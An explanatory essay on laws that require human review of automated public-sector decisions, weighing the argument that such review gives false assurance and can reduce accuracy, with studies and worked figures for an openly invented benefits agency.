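# The Case Against Requiring Human Review of Automated Decisions, and the Proposed Alternatives

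## What human review mandates require and what they are for

A human review mandate is a rule that an automated decision may take effect, or stand, only if a person reviews it or makes the final decision. Governments have written such rules for software that helps decide who receives welfare, which defendants wait for trial in jail and which families a child-protection office investigates. For example, a woman applies for housing support, and the benefits office's software compares the income on her form with a payroll record, finds a figure above the limit and denies the claim. The law requires a human check before the denial takes effect, so an official reads both documents and either confirms the denial or grants the claim. Critics argue that the official adds less protection than lawmakers assume, that the check can worsen or delay decisions, and that other controls would serve applicants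 like this woman better.

The mandates address an old problem in public administration. Officials who decide claims should treat like cases alike, which favours fixed rules, but they should also respond to circumstances the rules didn't foresee, which favours discretion. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes how agencies adopt software for its promised accuracy, consistency and lower costs, and the public then objects to its errors, biases and inflexibility. Adding a person to the process seems to offer a way to keep the benefits and answer the objections.

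### Four forms of mandate

Lawmakers have worded the requirement in four main ways, and the woman's claim would go differently under each.

- **A bar on solely automated decisions.** The agency may not deny her claim unless a person takes a real part before the denial takes effect. The rule usually leaves open what that person has to do.
- **A human final decision.** The software may recommend a denial, but an official has to decide.
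- **"Meaningful" review.** An official has to take part, and the part has to amount to more than clicking "confirm".
- **Review on request, also called appeal.** The software denies the claim at once, and a person looks at the file only if the woman asks.

A bar, a final-decision rule and a meaningful-review rule all result in routine review, in which a person checks every case, or every case in a class, before the decision takes effect. Under review on request, agency staff check only the cases people bring back to them.

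Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose distinguishing such arrangements by whether the process would still produce a decision without the person. If it would not, the person is a "gate". If the process runs by default and the person can stop it or change its result, the person is a "switch". Routine review makes the official a gate, while review on request makes the official something close to a switch. The test concerns only the person's position in the process, so a compulsory sign-off is a gate even when the official signs everything without reading it.

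In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price define a "human in the loop" as an individual involved in a single, particular decision made in conjunction with an algorithm. They deliberately do not require the individual to be competent, because many existing laws put people into automated processes without making sure that they can do the job.

Green collected 41 documents that mandate human oversight of public-sector algorithms or give official guidance on it, and sorted them by the principle each one stresses. He found them by searching recent legislation on AI and privacy, academic and news coverage of AI regulation, and the papers of controversial American risk-scoring tools, namely those that courts use for defendants and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years. He goes on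 to argue that reviewers cannot do what these policies ask and that the policies legitimize faulty systems.

| What the document stresses | Number | Kinds of document |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting "solely" automated decisions | 20 | All laws or bills |
| Human discretion | 14 | 1 law, 3 pieces of guidance, 10 documents on the risk-scoring tools |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | 2 laws or bills, 5 pieces of guidance |

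Review on request has no separate row in the table because it appears within the laws that restrict solely automated decisions. Of the nineteen policies for which Green reports whether people can request human review of a solely automated decision, twelve explicitly allow it. Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa prohibit solely automated decisions by default, as the EU does, while Bahrain, Brazil, Québec and Uganda allow them but require protections.

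The discretion group consists largely of assurances that particular tools are acceptable because people remain free to disagree with them. Allegheny County's human services department stressed that its supervisors have "full discretion" over which calls to investigate. The supreme courts of Indiana (in the *Malenchik* case of 2010) and Wisconsin (in *Loomis*, 2016) accepted risk scores in criminal sentencing because judges can decide what weight to give them.

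Green's counts do not come from a random sample, and about a quarter of his documents concern the risk-scoring tools alone. Crootof and colleagues overstate his survey when they cite it for the claim that over forty government policies in the United States require human involvement, because his documents come from across the world and some are manuals or court rulings. The 23 laws and bills are a better guide to what legislators do, and 20 of them use the "solely automated" wording, which Green ranks as the least stringent of his three groups. Legislators outside Europe largely followed the European model, so that figure reflects copying as well as separate judgements that this is the right rule.

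None of the seven documents in that group precisely defines "meaningful". Green draws three requirements from them. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree with the software, must understand how it reaches its results, and must weigh all the relevant information without relying on the recommendation. European data-protection regulators say that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture", and that a decision does not escape the rules because somebody "rubber-stamped" it.

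A reviewer overrides the system by replacing its output with a different decision. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough independent checking. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds. An error of commission is following wrong advice against the evidence, as when the official confirms the woman's denial although pay slips in the same file show that the payroll record belongs to someone else. An error of omission is failing to act because the system raised no alert, as when the software grants a claim with two contradictory addresses and the official lets it through. Reviewers can also override correct outputs, so counting overrides is of little use until someone checks which of them were right.

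### What the law requires in 2026

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), headed *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" where the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the person has expressly consented, the decision is necessary for a contract, or EU or national law authorises it. Under the consent and contract exceptions, the organisation must offer at least human intervention, a chance for people to put their point of view and a way to contest the decision (EdLaw, *Automated individual decision-making*). A benefits office would most naturally use the third exception, which requires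 the authorising law itself to lay down "suitable measures", so whether a claimant can insist on a human being depends heavily on her country's statute. Crootof and colleagues relay Reuben Binns and Michael Veale's worry that Article 22 reaches only the last step of a process and misses automated scoring earlier in the chain. The EU's Court of Justice has since narrowed that gap. Baum and Laux note that its *SCHUFA* judgment held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

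EDRi (2026), a European digital rights group, objected in March 2026 to a European Commission proposal that would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A later EDRi piece, *The Digital Omnibus*, reports that a draft compromise among member states had dropped the change. The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, has already rewritten its version of the article around the phrase "meaningful human involvement" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 22A*) and around safeguards that people can invoke after the decision.

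The EU's AI Act instead regulates products. Article 14 of the adopted Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes software for deciding eligibility for public benefits. Crootof and colleagues describe the 2021 draft, which required providers, the companies that build the systems, to design them so that people could oversee them effectively while they were in use. The overseer had to be able to interpret the output correctly, notice anomalies, reject a bad output and stop the system, and had to remain aware of the human tendency to defer to machines.

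Many lawyers read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a person to approve a decision before it takes effect. Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 of the AI Act works differently, requiring someone outside the main process who is prepared and able to intervene effectively. If they are right, an agency could comply with Article 14 while its software issues denials that nobody has signed, provided that a competent person is watching and can step in. Whether those denials were lawful under the GDPR would be a separate question. People who cite the AI Act as proof that European law requires a human decision in every serious case are therefore reading too much into it.

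The Act's high-risk duties, including Article 14, do not apply yet because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed them. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the date for the uses listed in Annex III, which include benefits decisions, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into products have until 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same date for the end of the main roll-out.

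Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal agencies, is the plainest example of a final-decision rule. In the 2021 version that Green quotes, the strictest requirements applied to decisions likely to have a "high" or "very high" impact. Agencies could not make those decisions without "specific human intervention points" along the way, and "the final decision must be made by a human". Washington State's rule applies only to facial recognition. A 2020 law lets state and local agencies use the technology for certain purposes, but only if high-impact decisions receive "meaningful human review".

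### What the reviewer is there to do

Lawmakers who require human review rarely specify what the reviewer is supposed to achieve. Crootof and colleagues think this is the central mistake, since nobody can judge whether a reviewer has succeeded at an unstated task. They identify nine roles that lawmakers might have in mind, including some that lawmakers would not readily admit to, and call the list illustrative.

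Most defences of human review start with correction, which covers three jobs. The reviewer may fix a factual mistake, such as a payroll record that belongs to another worker of the same name. The reviewer may adjust a result that would be right for most people but is wrong for this one. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that rates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. A doctor whose patient is a Jehovah's Witness has to discard that assumption. In the benefits office, the equivalent is a month of overtime pay just before the woman lost her job, which the software reads correctly but which misrepresents what she lives on. The reviewer may also correct for bias, where the output fits the data but the data reflect an injustice, or where the system works less well for some groups. The standard example is facial recognition,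 which errs more often on Black women than on white men.

Another role of human review is to give reasons. An official can sometimes explain a result in terms that a claimant could understand or answer when the system cannot. Reasons help a person decide whether to accept a decision or challenge it, and they may make the decision look more legitimate. A 2021 study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman, which Crootof and colleagues cite, found that people regarded legal decisions as less legitimate as the involvement of AI increased. It also found that whether the data had been gathered for that decision or aggregated by a third party mattered far more than who decided. An explanation need not be true to make a decision look more legitimate, and an official who does not know why the software denied a claim can still invent a plausible one.

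Dignity is a separate reason for requiring human review. In the strong version of the argument, deciding a serious matter by software treats a person as an object, and human attention is itself a form of respect. In a weaker version, which Crootof and colleagues call perhaps more palatable, the human matters because they can listen to context or give the claimant a chance to answer.

The official who reviews a decision may be there to bear responsibility for it. That is fair if the official has the power, information, judgement and time to decide, but not if they have none of these and take the blame for a system that others designed and bought. Researchers on automated aviation coined the term "liability sponge" for people in that position.

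The remaining roles have less to do with the individual decision. A person can slow a process down, which is useful where speed causes harm, as in high-frequency trading. A person can also be the backup when the system fails, like a pilot who takes over from the autopilot. A clerk can act as an interface, typing in a claimant's details and explaining the software's output. Requiring a human can protect jobs, which Crootof and colleagues call the "warm body" role, though this protects the reviewers rather than the claimants. Finally, a reviewer may be there only to show that automation has been addressed, as a substitute for regulation. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop serve this purpose.

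These purposes require reviewers to have different powers. A reviewer who corrects errors must be able to change the result. One who gives reasons must understand the result but does not need the power to change it. A "liability sponge", who is there to take the blame, needs only to be present. A mandate's purpose also affects which evidence matters. A finding that reviewers miss errors counts heavily against a mandate meant to catch them. It counts very little against a mandate based on the view that a machine should not decide people's claims, or one meant to slow an agency down. Much of the dispute over human review arises because critics attack it as a way to correct errors, while defenders fall back on dignity or responsibility.

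Statutes also mix these purposes. Under the draft AI Act, oversight was meant to prevent or minimise risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights". Crootof and colleagues read this aim as mostly corrective and partly about protecting dignity. They quote Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, who say that human involvement in data-protection law usually rests on dignity. An agency subject to both laws may therefore need one official both to correct decisions and to protect people's dignity.

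### The example agency

Arguments about accuracy and delay are hard to follow without numbers, and real agencies rarely publish all the figures together. The worked numbers here are made up and describe an invented benefits office called the example agency.

The example agency receives 100,000 claims a year. Its software grants 70,000 and denies 30,000. It makes 5,000 mistakes: 3,000 wrongful denials, in which an eligible person gets nothing, and 2,000 wrongful grants, in which an ineligible person gets paid. The other 68,000 grants and 27,000 denials are correct.

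| | Software grants | Software denies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant is eligible | 68,000 | 3,000 | 71,000 |
| Claimant is not eligible | 2,000 | 27,000 | 29,000 |
| Total | 70,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |

The software decides 5% of claims wrongly. Officials who decide from the file without seeing the software's output get 8% wrong, or 8,000 of the 100,000 claims a year, which is 3,000 more than the software. One in ten of the software's denials is wrong, compared with one in 35 of its grants. It wrongly denies 3,000 claims a year, including that of the woman with the misread payroll record.

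The table also provides a benchmark for override rates. A perfect reviewer would override 5% of the software's outputs if they checked every claim, and 10% of the denials if they checked only those. An official who confirmed everything would sign off on all 5,000 mistakes. The 8% figure is not enough to predict where a real reviewer would fall between these extremes, because judging a claim from scratch is a different task from judging it with the software's answer on the screen.

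## The argument that human review gives false assurance

Critics argue that real reviewers miss many of a system's mistakes, while courts, agencies and claimants assume that they catch nearly all of them. Green makes the fullest case. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Reviewers do not reliably catch a system's flaws.
2. The promise of review persuades courts, agencies and the public to accept systems that they would otherwise reject.
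3. When a system does harm, blame moves from the people who chose it to the person who signed the decision.
4. So a mandate can leave people less protected than they would be without one.

Human review that doesn't work wastes money, but it does harm only because people rely on it.

### Whether reviewers catch a faulty system

Police in London oversaw a live facial recognition system and did not have to follow it. According to research that Green cites, they judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Two experiments have since tested reviewers, one with a discriminatory system and one with a system that breaks down.

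The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, ran the first. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, began with 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany, who did two tasks. In one, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. In the other, they each received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to send back to the lender. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

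Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each looked at 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. They earned more if an applicant they picked performed well. 460 of the professionals decided alone, 474 saw the fair model's grades and 477 saw the generic model's. The researchers told the last group that relying on the grades might lead them to discriminate.

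The warning had little effect. The professionals followed the generic model as often as the fair one, and afterwards they did not rate it as less fair. They didn't follow either model closely. Even when the gap between two applicants' grades was as large as the scale allowed, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had ignored the grades.

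That small influence still changed who got chosen. Italian applicants did worse when professionals saw the generic model's grades, and the shift was larger among Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against their compatriots when they decided alone. The results on gender are less clear. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. In the conference paper, Gaudeul and colleagues report that the generic model turned this into discrimination against women. The detailed results in the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), instead show that the bias against men shrank overall and reversed among male professionals.

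So professionals who were completely free to reject a discriminatory recommendation did not prevent discrimination. The experiment is a weaker test of reviewers whose job is to look for discrimination, because the researchers paid these professionals to pick good performers and didn't ask them to check the grades for discrimination. The professionals also had nothing to check the grades against, since they saw the same facts about each applicant as the generic model did. One finding from the follow-up interviews does apply to a benefits office. The 13 professionals who took part saw themselves as representing their employer's perspective and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. In the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), Commission staff concluded that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination", even though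 the EU's AI Act relies on it.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, studied a system that works at first and then fails. They asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. They told participants the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that 90% were right in the first ten cases, 60% in the next ten, 50% in the third ten and none in the last ten. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with the image of a different recording, as an extra clue that the system had broken.

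The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where the AI's answer was always wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, this means that participants accepted the AI's wrong answer 42% of the time on average. Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's answer, which measured their unaided accuracy. That accuracy did not fall significantly over the experiment, and from the second block on it was higher than the accuracy people reached with the AI. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned the declining reliability unprompted, and 18 said they had noticed the decline when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

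The participants' confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves before doubting the AI.

In practice, a system would rarely be wrong ten times in a row, and a doctor on a ward could examine the patient. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could have played a part, but it is unlikely to be the main cause because the participants' unaided answers stayed steady. Participants still caught more than half of the errors in the last block, which is better than letting the broken system decide alone but worse than a doctor working without AI. The trial is evidence that reviewers do not reliably catch flaws, but not that they are useless.

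The reviewers in a benefits office would find a breakdown harder to see. Suppose the example agency's payroll data became corrupted and the software wrongly denied 6,000 eligible people a year instead of 3,000. An official who checks 20 denials a day would see three or four wrong ones instead of about two, and would have to recognise them as wrong to notice the increase. Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and developers, who can track the results of many cases, may be better placed to detect a malfunction than a physician treating patients under time pressure.

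### How the promise of review wins acceptance

*State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin sentencing case, is Green's main example of human review making a doubtful system acceptable. The system was COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. Eric Loomis argued that a trial court had violated his right to due process by using his COMPAS scores at sentencing, when neither he nor the court knew how the software produced them. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley's opinion (*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, 2016) upheld the trial court's order, and all seven justices voted for that result. The Wisconsin Law Journal (2016) reported that trial courts could use such scores as long as judges also considered other factors.

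Green identifies two worries behind the ruling and argues that judicial discretion resolves neither. The court was concerned that COMPAS scores could be wrong or biased, so it required a written list of concerns about the tool to accompany them and relied on judges to use their discretion. But the court also praised risk assessments for their accuracy. A judge who reads that the tool is reliable, but also that it may be unreliable, still cannot tell whether a particular defendant's score is wrong or biased.

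The court's other concern was due process. It held that a score could inform a sentence but not determine it, and it upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. Green sees a contradiction in this. Scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use them if they may accompany only sentences that a judge would have reached anyway.

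That objection overstates what the court decided. A score can influence a sentence without determining it, as a reference can influence a hiring decision. The court found that one man would have received the same sentence without the score, but it did not rule that scores may never change a sentence. Green's other point is stronger. Judges may not realise how much a score has influenced them, so a judge's statement that the sentence would have been the same is weak evidence that it would have been. He concludes that if the court would not allow COMPAS without human oversight, it had little evidence for allowing it with oversight.

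The vendor, equivant, presented the ruling as an endorsement. In the full heading of its *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, it wrote that the court "Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing", although the text below quoted the court's condition that judges observe the limitations and cautions in the opinion.

Agencies use the same defence. According to Green, the Austrian Public Employment Service praises the objectivity and precision of the algorithm that helps it decide what assistance to offer job seekers, but answers critics by calling the algorithm a "second opinion" that a person reviews. Allegheny County claimed that its child-welfare tool would have "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because its workers were willing to use their own discretion.

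Officials in these examples defended systems by pointing to the human reviewer, but the examples don't show that they would have given the systems up without that defence. *Loomis* comes closest to showing this, because the court made its approval conditional on how judges use the scores. Martin and Waldman's finding on legitimacy makes it plausible that a visible human wins public acceptance, but it does not show that a particular agency got a bad system approved that way.

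Laws against "solely" automated decisions also give agencies a reason to add a token reviewer. Green reads these laws as exempting any decision with even nominal human involvement. The example agency could assign someone to spend 30 seconds on each of its 30,000 denials, and so avoid the rules on automated decisions with only 250 hours of work a year. Legal scholars whom Green cites call this "skeuomorphic humanity", the impression that a person is deciding when no person is. A plainer word is "humanwashing", modelled on "greenwashing".

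European regulators do not count rubber-stamping as human involvement, so the loophole is narrower in practice than on paper. But regulators must be able to recognise rubber-stamping, and some official guidance treats very frequent agreement with the software as a sign of it. A reviewer can easily pass that test while giving applicants little protection. An official at the example agency who overturned 10% of the denials at random would match a perfect reviewer's override rate, but would on average correct only 300 of the 3,000 wrongful denials and pay 2,700 people who were not eligible.

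### Who takes the blame

Detroit police made the first known arrest in the United States to result from a faulty facial recognition match. The man they arrested was Black, and Green describes the match as clearly incorrect. All three companies that produced the system blamed the investigators. In 2021 Detroit's police chief told *60 Minutes* that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed sloppy investigative work. By then the detective and the commanding officer had faced discipline.

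The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, so investigators would have had to reject 24 of every 25 matches. Green holds the chief and the vendors responsible because they introduced a poorly tested tool, of a kind known to be less accurate on Black faces, in the American city with the largest share of Black residents.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the detective's position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and the organisation that chose it. The aviation researchers' "liability sponge" is much the same idea.

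Who takes the blame also affects what gets fixed. Suppose the woman with the misread payroll record complains, and the example agency's managers find an official's signature on her denial. They can reprimand the official and close the complaint. The rule that matched her to another worker's record stays in place and keeps producing wrongful denials for officials to sign.

The Detroit officers did investigate badly, and their chief was entitled to say so. The mistake was to blame only them, and a law could hold the official, the agency's leaders and the vendor all responsible for the same decision. The case shows that organisations blame the person nearest the decision when they can, and a mandate makes this easier by ensuring that someone is always in that position. It does not show that a legal mandate shifted the blame, because Green does not trace the investigators' role to any statute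 requiring review.

### When a mandate leaves people worse off

Whether people end up less protected depends on what the agency would have done without the reviewers. Suppose a fault in the example agency's payroll matching causes 1,000 of its 3,000 wrongful denials. Officials review every denial and catch one in five of those 1,000, so 800 people a year still lose their benefits. The reviewers reassure the managers, who never repair the fault.

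Without reviewers, the agency might have repaired the fault because complaints piled up, or because the ministry refused to approve software that nobody checked. If the chance of that is *p*, the expected number of wrongful denials from the fault is 1,000 × (1 − *p*). This equals 800, the number with reviewers, when *p* is 0.2, so the mandate does harm if the chance of a repair without it was above one in five. If the chance was one in two, the expected number would be 500, and the mandate would cause 300 more wrongful denials a year.

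The threshold of one in five equals the share of errors that the reviewers catch because, when reassurance stops all repairs, a mandate does harm if the chance of repair without it is greater than the reviewers' catch rate. If review doesn't affect whether the agency repairs its software, any reviewer who catches some errors and doesn't spoil correct decisions leaves people better off. The argument therefore depends on the claim that review makes people complacent, however bad the reviewers are. Neither *Loomis* nor the Detroit arrest gives an estimate of *p*.

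The harm from false assurance also depends on what the software replaces. If the promise of review persuades a government to replace the example agency's unaided officials with the software, total mistakes fall from 8,000 to 5,000 a year even if the reviewers catch nothing. The government is better off, although it accepted the software for a bad reason. False assurance does more damage when the software is worse than what it replaced, or when the reviewer's presence prevents a repair that somebody would otherwise have made.

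Green wants agencies to justify an automated system publicly before they use it, and to produce evidence that any human oversight they propose will work. He does not conclude that they should let the software decide without human reviewers.

### Replies from defenders of review

The most direct reply to the claim that reviewers miss flaws is that the failures of badly staffed review do not show that review itself is flawed. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study had no independent information and no instruction to look for bias, and those interviewed asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. The physicians had no patient to examine and had heard that the system was almost always right. An official with the full file, enough time and a clear task might do much better.

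Green answers that the task itself is difficult. Agencies usually adopt software because it outperforms their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. He thinks judging whether a prediction is good is harder than making one. This is persuasive for forecasts such as the risk of a future arrest, because the reviewer cannot look up the answer. It is less persuasive when the software has used someone else's payroll record, because an official can discover the error by reading the pay slips. The case for well-staffed review therefore holds for checkable facts but largely fails for predictions. Critics can still object that a law requiring review without funding the time it takes will mostly produce badly staffed review.

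Lawmakers could respond to both the loophole and the claim that reviewers miss flaws by making the mandates stricter. In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Abrahamson agreed with the majority but wrote separately that a judge who considers COMPAS must put "a meaningful process of reasoning" on the record. A similar duty in a benefits office would make 30-second reviews easier to expose. It would not necessarily make them more accurate, because an official can write a plausible justification for a decision the software made.

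Other ways of tightening review have a mixed record. In some earlier studies, people did better when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the algorithm's. In the heart-sound trial this did not help overall, and in the last block the participants who had to answer first did worse, at 52% against 65%. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it, and explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. On this evidence, stricter rules can close much of the loophole, but lawmakers cannot yet write requirements that will make reviewers dependable.

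Green also answers that perfect review would make matters worse in some cases. If reviewers corrected every mistaken facial recognition match, it would be harder to argue that the police shouldn't use the technology at all. But that is an objection to facial recognition, and it matters only to people who think the technology is unjust even when it is accurate. Hardly anyone thinks a correct decision about housing support is unjust. And if reviewers did catch every error, their assurance would not be false.

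The best evidence for defenders of human review comes from Allegheny County, where a software fault created something close to a natural experiment. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied the call workers who decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs investigation. The county's tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home was 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation. For a time the tool miscalculated some of its inputs, often by reading zeros from the county's databases instead of the correct values, and displayed some wrong scores. The workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

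The result contradicts the claim that people cannot notice a system's errors, and it comes from experienced staff doing their ordinary work. Green acknowledges the study but cites other evidence that algorithmic errors make experts' judgements worse. The workers most likely succeeded because they did not depend on the score. They had heard the call and could consult the county's records themselves. In its summary of the study, *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) attributes the better decisions to the workers' access to those records, which showed the correct child-welfare history while the tool was miscalculating it.

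De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a score as wrong when it differed from the one the model should have produced. Their study therefore tested whether workers noticed a data fault, not whether they noticed when a properly working model misjudged a family. Many of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones. For the example agency, the study gives good reason to expect that an official who reads the pay slips will catch many of the misread payroll records. It gives much less reason to expect the official to notice a badly chosen income rule, which would look correct in every file.

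## When a reviewer makes decisions less accurate or less consistent

Reviewers who catch errors, as the call workers in Allegheny County did, can still leave an agency with more errors than it started with, because they also change decisions that were right. Most of a good system's decisions are right, so even a low rate of mistaken overrides can add more errors than a high rate of good overrides removes.

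### The break-even point

Let *e* be the share of cases that the system decides wrongly, *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer spoils. Out of *N* cases, the system gets *e* × *N* wrong and (1 − *e*) × *N* right. The reviewer removes *d* × *e* × *N* errors and adds *f* × (1 − *e*) × *N* new ones. Errors therefore fall only if

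*d* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*), which is the same as *d*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*.

The right-hand side is the number of correct decisions the system makes for each wrong one. The example agency's software makes 95,000 correct decisions and 5,000 wrong ones, so its officials have to be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one.

| Errors corrected (*d*) | Correct decisions spoiled (*f*) | *d*/*f* | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors after review |
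|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 15 | 1,500 | 1,900 | 5,400 |
| 30% | 1% | 30 | 1,500 | 950 | 4,450 |
| 92% | 8% | 11.5 | 4,600 | 7,600 | 8,000 |

The last row describes an official who ignores the software and decides every claim from the file, with the usual 8% error rate. If the official's errors are independent of the software's, the official corrects 92% of the software's errors but still raises the total number of errors from 5,000 to 8,000.

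For yes-or-no decisions, the condition is simply that more than half of the reviewer's overrides must be right. In the first row, 1,500 of 3,400 overrides (44%) are right, and in the second, 1,500 of 2,450 (61%) are. The override rate alone does not show whether a reviewer makes decisions more or less accurate. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, people who use RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, agree with it 96.8% of the time. Their 3.2% override rate falls between the harmful reviewer's 3.4% and the helpful reviewer's 2.5%.

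The extra errors can also fall on the people the mandate is meant to protect. If the official in the first row is equally likely to overturn a correct grant and a correct denial, wrongful grants fall slightly, from 2,000 to 1,940, but wrongful denials rise from 3,000 to 3,460, because there are 68,000 correct grants to overturn. The threshold is only 9 for denials alone, where one output in ten is wrong.

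Review becomes harder to justify as systems improve. At an error rate of 1%, review improves accuracy only if the official is more than 99 times as likely to correct a wrong decision as to spoil a correct one. An official who corrects 30% of the errors can therefore spoil no more than about one correct decision in 330 without reducing overall accuracy.

### People and machines against machines alone

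Much of the research on AI assistance asks whether a machine improves people's decisions, but a review mandate raises the question of whether a person improves the machine's. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, the machine alone and the two together. It reported differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. The combinations beat people alone (*g* = 0.64) but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). In tasks where people chose between set options, as a benefits official does, the loss was slightly larger (*g* = −0.27).

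For an agency, the average matters less than whether people or the machine performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but it did worse than the machine alone when the machine was better (*g* = −0.54). People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so the experiments are close to what a final-decision rule requires. The example agency's software is more accurate than its officials, so it belongs with the cases where the machine was better.

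One of the pooled experiments gave people the same interface for different tasks, with a system that was right 73% of the time on each. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the system, four points below the system alone. When identifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with it. The threshold for a system that is wrong 27% of the time is only 2.7, and the people judging hotel reviews still fell short of it. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task than the machine are also worse at judging when to trust it.

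*Humanwashing* (2026), a commentary on claims about human oversight, goes too far when it infers from these results that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. Suppose the example agency's software improves from 5% errors to 1%, and its officials still correct 30% of errors and wrongly change 1% of correct decisions. Errors after review fall from 4,450 to 1,690 a year, so claimants are much better off. But review used to reduce errors by 550 a year, and now it increases them by 690.

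Most of the 2024 evidence concerns older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. In 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the eight outliers. The researchers audited only small samples of their agents' work, and the studies measured speed and creative quality as well as accuracy. Still, the agreement with the 2024 result is notable because the two sets of studies hardly overlap.

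### Why overrides go wrong

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, just over half of them students at a technical university in Zurich, to predict how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and an estimate from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers chose estimates that were almost identical across the two sources. The estimate was final for 108 participants, while the other 184 could change it. Those 184 changed it 63% of the time, and their predictions were off by 18.0 percentile points on average, compared with 17.4 in the group that could not make changes.

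That loss is small. The more worrying result is that participants intervened less on the worst estimates. They changed 60% of the estimates that were at least 26 points off and 64% of the others, and their changes to the bad ones were smaller. Sele and Chugunova conclude that people failed to act as an "emergency brake". But their participants had the same nine facts about each student as the model. If a student did far better than those facts would suggest, nobody could have told from the profile that the estimate was badly off. The experiment is good evidence about reviewers who have no information beyond what the system uses.

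The right to intervene did make participants more willing to use the model. They chose it over the other person 66% of the time when they could not change its estimates, and 7 percentage points more often when they could. If officials will use software only when they can override it, then even with a reviewer who raises the example agency's errors to 5,400, using the software is better than having officials work without it and make 8,000.

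In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without predictions from a 2019 AI model. The model was more accurate than 78% of them. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' assessments closer to the model's but did not make them more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the model gave a disease a very low probability and worsened when its prediction was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

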